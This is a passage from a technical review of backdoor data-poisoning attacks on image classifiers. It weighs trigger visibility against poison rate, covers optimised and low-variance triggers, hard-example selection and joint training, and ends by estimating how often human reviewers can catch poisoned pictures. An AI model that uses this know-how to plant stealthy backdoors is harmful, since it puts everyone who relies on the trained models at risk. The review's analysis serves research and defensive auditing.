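| 50 | 0.031 | 58% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.017 | 28% | 98% |

In the third column, the test trigger stays the same, so success rises and falls with the weight. In the last column, the test trigger grows with the training trigger, which more than offsets the falling weight. An attacker who can show a strong trigger at test time, as Chen and colleagues did with their sunglasses, may therefore do better by training on a weaker one.

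*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* also tested for the peak in a deep network, a ResNet-18 trained to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The trigger was a 2 × 2 patch added to the top left corner, at a poison rate of 5%. The training strength ran from 0 to 1.5 in 20 steps, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the test strength stayed at 0.5. The patch covers 12 values, so a strength of 0.5 changes each by 0.5/√12, or about 37 levels out of 255. Attack success, averaged over 25 runs, again peaked at a finite training strength and then fell.

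Benign accuracy rose with the training strength in the same experiment. A very faint trigger leaves the poisoned pictures looking like ordinary aeroplanes labelled "car", so they act as labelling errors and disturb what the model learns about the two classes. With a stronger trigger, the model can associate the wrong labels with the patch instead. Seddik and Seddik's theory hardly shows this effect, because it assumes unlimited data and predicts no change in benign accuracy to first order in π. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* attributes the effect to the random errors a model makes when it has few examples per dimension. A faint trigger can therefore lower benign accuracy as well as require more poison.

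### Directions in which the data hardly vary

In both of Seddik and Seddik's laws, the required strength is proportional to 1/T. Since T² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v contains the inverse of the covariance, T is large in directions where the data vary little, so a trigger in such a direction needs less strength. Seddik and Seddik state the opposite, that T is large when the trigger points along directions in which the data already vary, and conclude that a trigger in a high-variance direction needs less strength.

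A small example shows that the formula and the text cannot both be right. Suppose the attacker can choose between two directions, both perpendicular to the difference between the classes. Clean inputs have a standard deviation of 2 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, so

Σ = [4, 0; 0, 0.25] and Σ⁻¹ = [0.25, 0; 0, 4]

For v = (1, 0), T² is 0.25 and T is 0.5. For v = (0, 1), T² is 4 and T is 2. With S = 1.5 and 1% poison, the simple laws give these strengths for 90% success:

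| Trigger direction | Standard deviation of clean data | T | α, linear | α, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 50.1 | 11.9 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 12.5 | 3.0 |

A trigger in the low-variance direction needs a quarter of the strength of one in the high-variance direction. A feature learner needs the trigger to move inputs by about six standard deviations, and each standard deviation is a smaller distance in the low-variance direction. Clean inputs vary little in that direction, so a trigger there is easy to recognise.

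*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* proves the same result for its least-squares model: at any fixed strength, the best trigger direction is the one in which the data vary least. It also tests 20 directions on the ResNet-18, ranging from very low to very high variance, with both strengths at 0.5. The attack worked best in low-variance directions. Seddik and Seddik used the direction of highest variance in their own experiments to represent a stealthy attacker. By their formula, this is the direction in which a backdoor is hardest to plant.

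The variance result may explain some of the exceptions to the trade-off. Photographs consist largely of smooth areas, so they vary little in the direction of a fine, regular pattern. Zhang and colleagues' faint checkerboard is such a pattern, and networks apparently learned it at a 1% poison rate on CIFAR-10. This explanation remains a guess, because nobody seems to have measured the variance of clean images along that trigger.

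### How trigger size depends on the amount of data

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reached the same conclusion about direction without assuming a linear model. In its setup, the attacker shifts a fixed share of all inputs by the same vector and relabels them. The analysis covers how fast the trained model's errors shrink as the number of training examples n grows. An attack counts as successful if the errors on clean and on triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as a clean model's errors on clean inputs.

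For Gaussian data, they prove that the lowest-variance direction is best and that the trigger's length must grow like √(ln n). A rough version of the argument goes as follows. The attack causes errors where clean and triggered inputs overlap. If the clean data have standard deviation σ along the trigger, the share of them lying more than a distance r from the centre falls roughly as exp(−r²/2σ²). If a clean model's error shrinks as n^(−γ), for some constant γ, the overlap has to shrink as fast, which requires

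r² ≈ 2γσ² ln n

This growth is slow. Going from 10,000 to a million examples raises √(ln n) by only 22%. The poison rate stays fixed, so the trigger has to grow only because the standard for success becomes stricter with more data. Seddik and Seddik instead hold the standard at 90% and reduce the poison rate.

When σ is zero, clean data do not vary in the trigger's direction. Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of any size then succeeds, provided the learning method can represent both tasks and has enough data. They argue that high-dimensional data often have such directions, and that this explains why imperceptible triggers can work.

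Their simulation is less conclusive than the proof. They centered two classes at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and poisoned 20% of 100 training points. Of the five trigger angles they tried, the vertical one gave the fewest errors on triggered inputs. But the vertical direction both has the lowest variance and is perpendicular to the difference between the classes, so the simulation does not show which property helped.

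They also trained networks on handwritten digits with a 2 × 2 corner patch, using pixel values from 1 to 30 out of 255 and a poison rate of 5%. The corner is normally black (0), so the patch's pixel value equals the size of the change. The attack success rate was 72% at a value of 1, 91% at 3 and 99% at 30. This fits the theorem fairly well, because clean digits hardly vary in that corner. Benign accuracy rose from 82% to 99% over the same range, in line with the effect that *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* describes.

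The corresponding test on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret because the patch replaced the original pixels, so its pixel value does not measure trigger strength. Success rose from 51% at a pixel value of 1 to 99% at 30, but a patch with a value of 1 is almost black and changes a bright corner more than a patch with a value of 30 does.

Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack can succeed when the poison rate shrinks towards zero. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single poisoned example can be enough if it is strong enough. For one kind of linear classifier, the guarantee requires a poisoned input about n × a times as long as the longest clean input, where n is the number of inputs and a is an upper bound on how closely any clean input lines up with the poisoned one. With 50,000 inputs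 the size of CIFAR-10 pictures and a poisoned input pointing in a random direction, a is roughly 0.08, so the factor is about 4,000.

No picture with valid pixel values could be that long. However, the guarantee covers the worst case, and Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% success on real datasets with far smaller inputs. They do not study whether anyone would notice the poisoned example. Their result is the extreme case of the trade-off, where one poisoned example can replace many only if its trigger is much stronger. The linear budget curve shows a similar trend, with trigger strength growing as √n when the attacker poisons a single example.

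### From Gaussian data to pictures

Seddik and Seddik tested their laws on artificial data modelled on three image datasets. For each pair of classes, such as ships and birds from CIFAR-10, they estimated the centres and the covariance, drew 10,000 points from Gaussians with those values, and trained models on these points instead of the actual pictures. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. These results confirm the algebra for realistic covariances, but they don't establish whether the laws hold for real pictures.

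One result also conflicts with the theory, under which the linear and feature-learning models should have the same benign accuracy. On handwritten digits, the feature learner scored 97% and the linear model 85%, so the two may differ in more than their ability to detect the trigger. Seddik and Seddik also report that a neural network could be backdoored with a weaker trigger when it learned its features than when they were frozen. They do not describe the network, so this result is hard to assess.

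*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* offers better evidence for the Gaussian assumption in linear models. It trained logistic regression on real CIFAR-10 images and on Gaussian data with the same means and covariance, and the resulting curves matched closely. This result may not extend to deep networks, which can also respond to edges and shapes that a covariance matrix does not capture.

The exponents do not fit the best experiment on a single trigger very well. Turner and colleagues' corner pattern needed more than 75 poisoned pictures at an amplitude of 64. At an amplitude of 16, a quarter as strong, it should need 16 times as many under the linear law, or over 1,200, and 256 times as many under the fourth-power law, which is more than the whole class contains. But 300 were enough for the attack to work, though with less success than at 64. The models do not cover clean-label attacks on pictures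 with an added perturbation, as this one was, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on using either exponent to predict how much poison a real attack needs.

Comparisons between different triggers fit even less well. The blend has about 89 times the mean squared error of the BppAttack quantisation. If only the size of the change mattered, the quantisation would need 89 times as much poison under the linear law and almost 8,000 times as much under the other law. On CIFAR-100, Tajalli and colleagues measured nearly the same success for both at a poison rate of 0.3%. However, the attacker controlled the training for BppAttack. All of these models also assume that the trigger adds the same vector to every picture, which rounding does not do. This assumption also excludes warps and other sample-specific triggers.

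In these models, α measures only the size of a change, and triggers blended at the same ratio can differ widely in visibility, as Chen and colleagues' cartoon and noise pattern did. The models can predict that a weaker trigger in a given direction needs more poison. To predict that a less visible trigger needs more poison, they would also need a measure of how visible a change in each direction is to a person.

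## Whether attackers can avoid the trade-off

The mathematical models predict how strong a trigger has to be when its direction is given. Real attackers can also search for a pattern that people barely see but networks respond to strongly. They can choose which pictures to poison, use a stronger trigger after training than during it, or train the network themselves.

An opaque patch is a good standard for judging these methods, because it asks so little of the attacker. Qi and colleagues' patch reached 99.9% success on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned pictures, and pasting it on takes no knowledge of the network or of the other pictures. An attack would escape the trade-off completely if it did as well with a trigger that people rarely notice. It would have to meet four conditions at once:

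- People rarely notice the trigger, both in the training data and when the attacker uses it.
- The attack needs no more poisoned examples than the patch.
- Its success rate is about as high.
- The attacker needs no extra knowledge, such as a copy of the training data, and no control over the training.

### Triggers computed to suit the network

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argued that hiding a trigger from people weakens its signal to the network. Optimised triggers are an attempt to avoid this trade-off. The attacker adjusts the pattern until a stand-in network, called a surrogate model, responds strongly to it, while keeping the change to each pixel within a small fixed limit. Networks trained on similar data tend to respond to similar patterns, so the victim's network should learn the trigger from fewer poisoned pictures.

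Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, measured how much this helps. Their attack, SIBA, alters at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, by at most 8 levels out of 255. Even if all three colour values of those pixels change by the full amount, the PSNR is 40.2 decibels, about the same as for the BppAttack quantisation. They poisoned 1% of the dataset, or 500 pictures, and compared three patterns under the same limits:

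| Pattern | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Optimised values, positions not optimised | 88.5% | 66.4% |
| Optimised values and positions (SIBA) | 97.6% | 91.2% |

The limits on size were the same, so the large difference between the first and last rows comes from what the pattern contains and where it sits. SIBA also passed 90% on the ResNet with 250 poisoned pictures, while the other two patterns needed three or four times as many.

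Gao and colleagues also tested visibility on people. Twenty participants looked at five sets of five pictures each and tried to pick the one with the trigger. They were right 23% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With about 100 answers, a difference of three points could easily be due to chance.

SIBA therefore comes close to meeting the conditions on visibility and success, but it uses more mislabeled pictures than the patch (250 rather than 150) and also needs data to train the surrogate. With 10% of the training set, or 5,000 pictures, the attack still succeeded 97.1% of the time, but with 5% this fell to 65.4%. The surrogate doesn't need to have the same architecture as the victim's network.

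Some of the attack's success may not come from the backdoor. Gao and colleagues computed the pattern by pushing a clean network towards the target label, so it might fool some networks that never trained on poisoned pictures. Gao and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues made an even fainter trigger in *LADDER*, an attack presented in 2025. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly varies a population of candidate triggers and keeps the best. They judged the candidates on how well they worked against a surrogate, how small they were, and how smoothly they varied across the picture, since smooth patterns survive image compression better than fine ones. On CIFAR-10, the chosen trigger had a PSNR of 44.8 decibels and a success rate of 99.99%. Success was above 99% on all five datasets, even though the surrogates had a different architecture from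 the victims' networks.

But Liu and colleagues poisoned 5% of each dataset, which is 2,500 mislabelled pictures in CIFAR-10. At that rate, even unoptimised triggers usually work. In the same comparison, FTrojan's fixed ripple pattern reached a 99.8% success rate at 41.2 decibels. LADDER's main advantage over FTrojan is robustness: after JPEG compression at 90% quality, FTrojan's success rate fell to 9.4% and LADDER's to 89.9%. This matters to an attacker whose pictures pass through a website or a phone before they reach the model. The experiments do not show whether a network could learn the LADDER trigger from a few hundred pictures. Liu and colleagues also measured visibility only with formulas, not by testing whether people could see the trigger.

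Narcissus, an attack from 2023, instead reduces the number of poisoned examples needed. It is the optimised clean-label pattern for which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a resistance point of nine pictures. The attacker needs examples of the target class and some unrelated public pictures, but not the whole training set. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* that it reaches 99% success on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned pictures, all correctly labelled, which is a sixth as many as the patch used.

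The Narcissus trigger has been classed as invisible, but its measurements don't support that. Liu and colleagues tested a dirty-label version on CIFAR-10 and measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 18.6 decibels, where a lower value means a larger change to the image. That is lower than the PSNR of the blend that fooled none of Zhang and colleagues' volunteers. PSNR can exaggerate how visible a noisy texture is, but a change this large is not faint.

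### An attack with five poisoned pictures

*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents Eminence, the attack with the strongest claim to avoiding the trade-off entirely. It was tested at a poison rate of 0.01%, which is five pictures in CIFAR-10 and ten in Tiny-ImageNet. The trigger makes the surrogate model's internal features nearly the same for every triggered picture, whatever the picture shows, rather than pushing pictures towards the target class. Because one pattern has to work on all classes, those features tend to fall between the classes, where ordinary pictures are rare. Few clean pictures there contradict the poisoned ones, so a handful of poisoned pictures can attach the target label to the whole region.

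Feng and colleagues report attack success rates from 94% to 100% on three convolutional networks and from 87% to 100% on three vision transformers. These ranges include clean-label and dirty-label attacks at three levels of attacker knowledge. At the lowest level, the attacker knows neither the network nor the victim's data and uses public or synthetic substitutes. Even then, the success rate on the convolutional networks was at least 99%.

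If the trigger is as hard to see as Feng and colleagues say, this attack meets nearly all the conditions. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, without a PSNR or a test with viewers. They blend the pattern into the whole picture and tested ratios from 0.05 to 0.2. Chen and colleagues used a ratio of 0.2 for both their obvious cartoon and their inconspicuous noise, so we can't judge how visible the pattern is from the ratio alone.

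Feng and colleagues also claim that benign accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point, but their own results for convolutional networks on Tiny-ImageNet show losses of 2.2 to 7.6 points. Ten poisoned images among 100,000 seem far too few to cause this, so something else in the training may have differed. Their comparison with older attacks is also too favourable to their own. They list the BadNets patch as needing a poison rate of 7% to pass 90% success, but Qi and colleagues passed 90% with a rate of 0.3%.

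Feng and colleagues support the attack with a proof that the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, k. The proof applies only once

kμ/2 > ε

Here ε is the largest lead that a triggered picture's true class can have over the target class before the poisoning, and μ is the average amount by which one poisoned example reduces that lead. In the same proof, one example's effect on the model's parameters is at most a constant divided by the size of the dataset, N. The same must then hold for μ, so the condition implies

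k/N > constant × ε

The proof behind Eminence requires a minimum poison rate proportional to ε. A fainter trigger limits the patterns the attacker can choose from. The best remaining pattern cannot bunch the features more tightly than before and will usually leave them more spread out, which makes ε larger. So even in this theory, a fainter trigger should generally need more poison. The proof is only a rough guide to the experiments, because it applies only to a loss that is strongly convex, with a single lowest point, which is not true of deep networks.

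### Poisoning the pictures that are hardest to classify

An attacker can also leave the trigger alone and choose more carefully which pictures carry it. This helps clean-label attacks.

This is because training gives more weight to hard examples. With the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network already gives to a picture's label, each training step raises that label's score in proportion to 1 − p. This value is 0.01 for an easy picture with p = 0.99 and 0.6, or 60 times as much, for a hard one with p = 0.4. The same step strengthens the network's response to whatever the picture contains, including the trigger. A hard picture's ordinary features also indicate its class less clearly, so the trigger helps more in predicting the label.

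Turner and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they perturbed their pictures. Choosing pictures that are already hard avoids that visible change.

To find such pictures, Wu and colleagues first train a network of their own on the clean data. They count how often each picture in the target class goes from correctly to wrongly classified as training proceeds, which researchers call a forgetting event. Earlier work had poisoned the pictures with the highest counts. Wu and colleagues also take into account which wrong classes the network confuses each picture with, and favour a more even spread. They then poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, which is 500 pictures or a tenth of the target class:

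| Trigger | Random pictures | Most often forgotten | Best of Wu and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white patch | 37.2% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| Blend | 53.4% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Quantisation of the blue channel | 1.4% | 74.4% | 82.5% |

The last trigger is a variant of BppAttack that rounds only the blue values, to which human eyes are least sensitive. It failed with random pictures but did about as well as the other two with chosen ones. Choosing the pictures also made up for using fewer of them. On CIFAR-100, the patch succeeded 80.5% of the time with 100 chosen pictures and 51.5% with 250 random ones.

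The most extreme result came from combining this method with Narcissus. With two poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, Narcissus succeeded 46.1% of the time when Wu and colleagues chose the pictures at random, and 96.1% when they used their rule. Feng and colleagues measured only 39.1% for Narcissus with five pictures. The training setup evidently makes a large difference with so few poisoned pictures, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

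Choosing pictures has drawbacks. The attacker needs the original training set, which someone who only contributes pictures would not have. The network used to choose the pictures can, however, differ from the victim's. Apart from the Narcissus result, success rates are also well below those of a dirty-label patch. On Tiny-ImageNet, the best rules reached success rates of only 39.0% for the patch and 43.9% for the blend, even with half of the target class poisoned. Results also varied with the target class. Across nine CIFAR-100 classes, one rule gave the patch success rates from 46.6% to 96.3%.

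In dirty-label attacks, the method lowers the success rate. With 25 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-100, the patch reached 69.3% when the pictures were chosen at random and 27.6% when Wu and colleagues chose them by one of their rules. They suggest that a clear picture of a cat labelled "aeroplane" is already as hard as it can be, because only the trigger supports the label. A picture that the network often confuses with other classes gives the network other features to use.

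Wu and colleagues also tried choosing training pictures in which the trigger is hard to see, such as pictures that are already dark where a black patch would go. When they added this requirement to their other improvements, the success rate fell from 86.2% to 77.7% for the patch and from 84.1% to 77.5% for the blend. This method also hides the trigger only in the training data. The black patch will still be conspicuous if the attacker later puts it on a picture of a bright sky.

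A more ambitious approach is to compute the poisoned examples themselves. Wu and colleagues describe Hayase and Oh's 2022 few-shot attack as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to train the victim's network on a candidate set of poisoned examples, and the outer problem is to find the set that gives the highest attack success. Retraining a network for every candidate set would take far too long, so Hayase and Oh approximate the training with neural tangent kernels, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn. The attacker needs a good idea of the victim's data and training method to make this approximation. The attack therefore uses fewer poisoned examples but does not fully avoid the trade-off, because it requires this extra knowledge.

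### A faint trigger in training and a strong one in use

An attacker can also train the network on a faint trigger and use a stronger version after the model is deployed, as Chen and colleagues did with their sunglasses. Turner and colleagues tried this with their corner pattern, and note that in some situations nothing limits how visible the trigger can be at that stage.

Gao and colleagues tried the same with SIBA. They trained on a faint trigger of 50 pixels, then strengthened those pixels at test time. They found that the strengthened triggers worked better than the original, and suggest that attackers could print them as physical patches. This result fits the linear models, in which a moderate training trigger can work better than a strong one if the test trigger is strong.

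This method moves the visible part of the attack from the training data to the moment of use, without making the attack as a whole less visible. Whether this helps the attacker depends on who is watching at that moment. A security guard next to a face-recognition door would see the strong trigger, but no one would be there to see it at an unattended door. The method doesn't meet the conditions for a full escape from the trade-off, because they require the trigger to be hard to notice both in the training data and in use.

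Amplifying the trigger at test time also makes the attack's success harder to measure, because a large enough patch can fool even a model without a backdoor, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov pointed out. Researchers who do this should therefore test the amplified trigger on a clean model too, and count only the difference in success rate as the backdoor's effect.

### Training the trigger and the model together

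An attacker who trains the network doesn't have to guess how it will respond to a trigger, as all the attackers discussed so far did. In LIRA, an attack from 2021, the attacker optimizes the trigger and the model together by alternating between two steps. The first adjusts the trigger so that the current model gives the target label, while keeping the change to the picture small. The second adjusts the model so that it classifies clean pictures correctly and triggered ones as the target. Over time, the trigger moves towards patterns that the model already responds to, and the model becomes more sensitive to the trigger. The model can therefore end up responding to a pattern that it might never have learned from a poisoned dataset.

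Liu and colleagues tested a simple form of joint training on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker minimises

a × (loss on clean and triggered pictures) + (1 − a) × (size of the trigger)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much success matters compared with faintness. Liu and colleagues trained ten times at each value. As a increased, the attack failed less often and the trigger grew. Most of the change happened between a = 0.425 and a = 0.475, and near the middle of this range, runs with the same weight gave very different results. Liu and colleagues used this instability to argue for their evolutionary algorithm, though better tuning might improve the results. But the experiment shows that faintness and success can conflict even when the attacker controls both the trigger and the model.

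Joint training also requires more access than contributing a few pictures to a public dataset. The attacker must run the training or publish a finished model that others download. The victim never sees the training pictures, so the attacker can put the trigger on as many as the training needs. The poison rate therefore no longer measures how much effort the attack takes or how likely someone is to discover it. The victim would have to look for the backdoor in the model itself, where a trigger that is invisible in pictures may still leave detectable traces.

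Joint training does not show whether attackers can avoid the trade-off with poisoned examples alone. The same is partly true of WaNet, BppAttack and the faint optimised trigger in *CLIP-Inspector*.

### A better exchange rate

Each method gives the attacker something, but at a price:

| Method | What the attacker saves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Faint optimised trigger (SIBA, LADDER) | Visibility, in training and in use | A surrogate model and some training data; 250 to 2,500 mislabelled pictures in the CIFAR-10 tests |
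| Optimised trigger for few examples (Narcissus, Eminence) | Poisoned examples: 5 to 25 pictures are enough on CIFAR-10 | Suitable data for computing the trigger; a large pattern for Narcissus and unmeasured visibility for Eminence |
| Poisoning hard pictures | Poisoned examples, and the visible perturbation in clean-label attacks | A copy of the training set; success usually below that of a dirty-label patch |
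| Stronger trigger in use | Visibility in the training data | A conspicuous trigger at the moment of attack |
| Joint training | Visibility in use, and any need to hide poisoned data | Control of the training |

These methods can lower the budget curve, which gives the trigger strength needed at each poison rate, without making it flat. An attacker with a lower curve can use a fainter trigger at the same poison rate. But as long as the curve slopes, making the trigger fainter still means poisoning more examples or accepting less success. For example, SIBA needs a third or a quarter as much poison as random noise of the same size, but its success still rose when Gao and colleagues increased the poison rate, the number of pixels changed or the size of each change.

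The trade-off also appears in tests of Eminence. Feng and colleagues describe the success rate at a blend ratio of 0.05 as relatively modest and conclude that such a weak trigger is hard for the network to memorise. The success rate rose sharply at 0.1 and approached 100% by 0.2. Their claims of near-perfect success and near-invisibility would be more convincing if they had measured both at the same ratio.

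For LADDER, the trade-off appears only when the trigger is very faint. At a poison rate of 5%, when Liu and colleagues optimized the trigger only for success, it had a PSNR of about 25.5 decibels and succeeded 99.9% of the time. Adding the goals of small size and robustness raised the PSNR to 44.8 decibels with no loss of success. When they dropped the goal of success, the trigger became even fainter, at about 48.8 decibels, and success fell to 94.8%. With fewer poisoned pictures, success would probably start to fall at a lower PSNR.

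Colour allows a more direct comparison between human and network sensitivity. Wu and colleagues applied the same coarse rounding to one colour channel at a time, with 2.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. The attack success rate was 84.1% for red, 72.2% for green and 68.6% for blue. With slightly finer rounding, it was 73.8% for green, 67.6% for red and 60.0% for blue. In both cases the network learned the blue trigger least well, and blue is also the colour people see least well. The match is incomplete, because people are most sensitive to green, but the network learned green best only with the finer rounding.

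Wu and colleagues also shrank the blended trigger from the full 32 × 32 picture to a 20 × 20 area, with 1% of the dataset poisoned. The attack's success rate fell 35 points with randomly chosen pictures, from 53.4% to 18.2%, and 14 points with the best-chosen pictures, from 84.9% to 70.7%. Choosing the pictures well therefore reduced the loss from using a smaller trigger by more than half.

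## What people can find by looking at training data

A trade-off between visibility and ease of learning should help people who check training data by eye, whether the trigger is conspicuous or faint. An attacker with a conspicuous trigger needs few poisoned pictures, but a reviewer who comes across one will recognise it. If the trigger is faint, the attacker has to plant more pictures, which gives the reviewer more chances to notice it.

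The argument depends on faint triggers needing more poisoned pictures. They often do at low poison rates, though SSBA and some optimised triggers are exceptions. The argument also depends on the reviewer happening to open a picture with the conspicuous trigger, and on people having a reasonable chance of seeing the faint one. Extra poisoned pictures don't help a reviewer who can't see the trigger in them.

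### Experiments with human viewers

Nguyen and Tran ran the test that later researchers copied. They took 25 photographs of German traffic signs, made a copy of each with a trigger added, and asked 40 people whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. They explained beforehand how the attack worked and what to look for, and participants could compare each triggered picture with its clean original. They repeated the test for five triggers, collecting 2,000 answers for each.

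Participants missed 38.6% of the warped pictures and wrongly flagged 17.4% of the clean pictures in the same set. They were therefore about three and a half times as likely to flag a warped picture as a clean one, although Nguyen and Tran describe the miss rate as not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

A simple model separates noticing from guessing. Let d be the chance that a viewer really notices the trigger, and f the share of clean pictures that viewers flag. If viewers who notice nothing flag triggered pictures at the same rate f, the share of triggered pictures they flag is h = d + (1 − d)f, which gives

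d = (h − f)/(1 − f)

For the warp, d is (0.614 − 0.174)/(1 − 0.174), or about 53%.

Two later studies used the same design. Wang and colleagues tested their BppAttack quantisation alongside the older triggers. In *LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues tested their jointly trained trigger, which changes pixel values by at most 0.5% of the full range, or about one level out of 255. The last column shows the values we get by applying the formula to their results.

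| Trigger | Test by | Triggered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | Nguyen and Tran | 98.6% | 10.1% | 98% |
| Patch | Nguyen and Tran | 91.3% | 6.1% | 91% |
| Patch | Wang and colleagues | 95.8% | 5.9% | 96% |
| Warp | Nguyen and Tran | 61.4% | 17.4% | 53% |
| Warp | Wang and colleagues | 58.0% | 21.8% | 46% |
| BppAttack quantisation | Wang and colleagues | 49.3% | 48.1% | 2% |
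| LIRA | Doan and colleagues | 39.2% | 40.0% | 0% |

Briefed viewers noticed the warp about half the time but could not detect the quantisation or LIRA. The 2% for the quantisation could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues' figures for the older triggers differ from Nguyen and Tran's, so they appear to come from new participants. The two estimates for the warp are reasonably close. Doan and colleagues apparently reused Nguyen and Tran's figures for the older triggers, since the numbers match to the decimal, so their study adds evidence only about LIRA.

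Tests with other designs have also found triggers that people can't pick out. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, hid a trigger in pictures that an image generator had made to enlarge small training sets. They briefed 20 people on typical triggers and showed them line-ups of one poisoned and four clean pictures, 200 for each of three datasets. Participants chose the wrong picture 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% expected from guessing. This matches Gao and colleagues' result for SIBA, which also used groups of five.

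The volunteers in *Megatron* (2024), a study of a clean-label attack on vision transformers, had an easier task. They saw a clean picture next to its poisoned version, in random order, and had to pick the poisoned one. For about half of the poisoned pictures, fewer than 48% of the answers were right. Volunteers may still have recognised a few of the others nearly every time, which would matter in an audit because finding one poisoned picture can be enough to raise suspicion.

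Researchers ran all of these tests to show that their own triggers were hard to see, but Wang and colleagues' figures for the warp are useful because they had no reason to make a competing trigger look good.

### From one picture to a whole dataset

Auditing a dataset is harder than any of these tests. Half of the pictures in Nguyen and Tran's test had the trigger, but in a dataset with a poison rate of 0.3%, only about one in 333 does. An auditor usually has no clean originals and doesn't know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. There are also too many pictures to check. At an assumed five seconds each, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would take about 69 hours, and ImageNet's 1.28 million would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year.

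A reviewer will therefore probably look at a random sample. If π is the poison rate over the whole dataset, the chance that any one picture is poisoned and that the reviewer notices it is πd. The chance of finding nothing in n pictures is (1 − πd)^n, so the chance of at least one find is

1 − (1 − πd)^n

This treats the pictures as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the dataset.

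Suppose a reviewer looks at 500 pictures, where π is the share of pictures that are poisoned and d is the chance that the reviewer recognizes a poisoned picture on seeing it. For a conspicuous trigger with π = 0.3% and d = 1, πd is 0.003, and the chance of finding at least one poisoned picture is 1 − 0.997^500, or about 78%. For a faint trigger with π = 5% and d = 0.01, πd is 0.0005 and the chance is about 22%. The second attacker is much less likely to be caught, despite planting almost 17 times as many poisoned pictures. The two attacks would be equally easy to find if the reviewer recognized 6% of the pictures with the faint trigger, because 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003.

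The reviewer's chances thus depend on πd rather than on the poison rate alone. A fainter trigger helps the attacker whenever d falls by a larger factor than π has to rise. For a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned picture, the reviewer needs to look at about 3/(πd) pictures, which is 1,000 for the conspicuous trigger in this example and 6,000 for the faint one.

By these numbers, the argument for inspection holds for the warp. Qi and colleagues needed a poison rate of 2% to plant it without controlling the training. At that rate, with d at about 50%, a sample of 500 would reveal the warp more than 99% of the time, making it easier to find than the conspicuous patch at 0.3%. For LIRA and the quantisation, d may be so close to zero that no realistic amount of extra poison would help the reviewer.

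However, the formula does not include false alarms. A sample of 500 at a poison rate of 2% contains about ten warped pictures and 490 clean ones. A reviewer who performed like Nguyen and Tran's participants would flag about six of the warped pictures and 85 of the clean ones, and would then have to tell them apart. Someone who expected fewer altered pictures would probably flag fewer clean ones but also miss more of the warped ones.

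People can also miss a conspicuous trigger if very few training pictures contain it. Feng and colleagues' Eminence attack used five poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10. A random sample of 500 training pictures would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them, however visible the trigger was.

The test closest to a realistic audit used text. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) put one poisoned sentence among 99 ordinary ones from a standard dataset for classifying text as positive or negative. They asked six machine-learning PhD students, all of whom had read the paper, to find anything suspicious. The students had unlimited time but did not know how many sentences, if any, were poisoned. Two of the six found the poisoned sentence.

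Xue and colleagues draw no conclusions from such a small test, and its share of poisoned text was unrealistically high. The students also did not see the labels. The labels might have helped, because the attack starts from sentences whose meaning contradicts their label, and the poisoned sentence complained about micromanagement.

### Wrong labels as a clue

In a dirty-label attack, a reviewer who misses the trigger can still spot a poisoned picture by its wrong label, so d should include the chance of noticing the label. If the reviewer notices half of the wrong labels, d is at least 0.5, however faint the trigger is.

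The argument for inspection is strongest when the poisoned pictures have wrong labels. With π = 5% and d = 0.5, a sample of 500 would turn up 12 or 13 wrong labels on average, and the chance of finding none is about three in a million. Using a fainter trigger can work against the attacker, because each additional poisoned picture it requires adds another wrong label.

Reviewers can find poisoned pictures even more easily by starting with those most likely to be mislabelled. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean examples. They then ranked the training pictures by that classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier gives the label a low probability. The top 300 contained about 20 poisoned pictures, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. They looked through the pictures with the highest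 loss and found several that were clearly mislabelled.

But finding some of the poisoned pictures is easier than removing all of them. About 80 remained outside the top 300, and Turner and colleagues found that the ordinary patch attack worked very well with only 75. A reviewer who deleted the 20 pictures found and trained on the rest would probably still get a backdoored model. Finding those 20 is more useful as a reason to distrust whoever supplied the data.

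Wrong labels are also ambiguous, because honest annotators make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong by accident and the reviewer notices half of all wrong labels. A sample of 500 pictures would then turn up two or three honest errors. At a poison rate of 0.3%, it would also turn up less than one poisoned picture on average, which the reviewer could easily dismiss as another mistake. At 5%, it would turn up about a dozen unrelated pictures, usually with the same wrong label, such as "bird", which would be hard to explain as carelessness.

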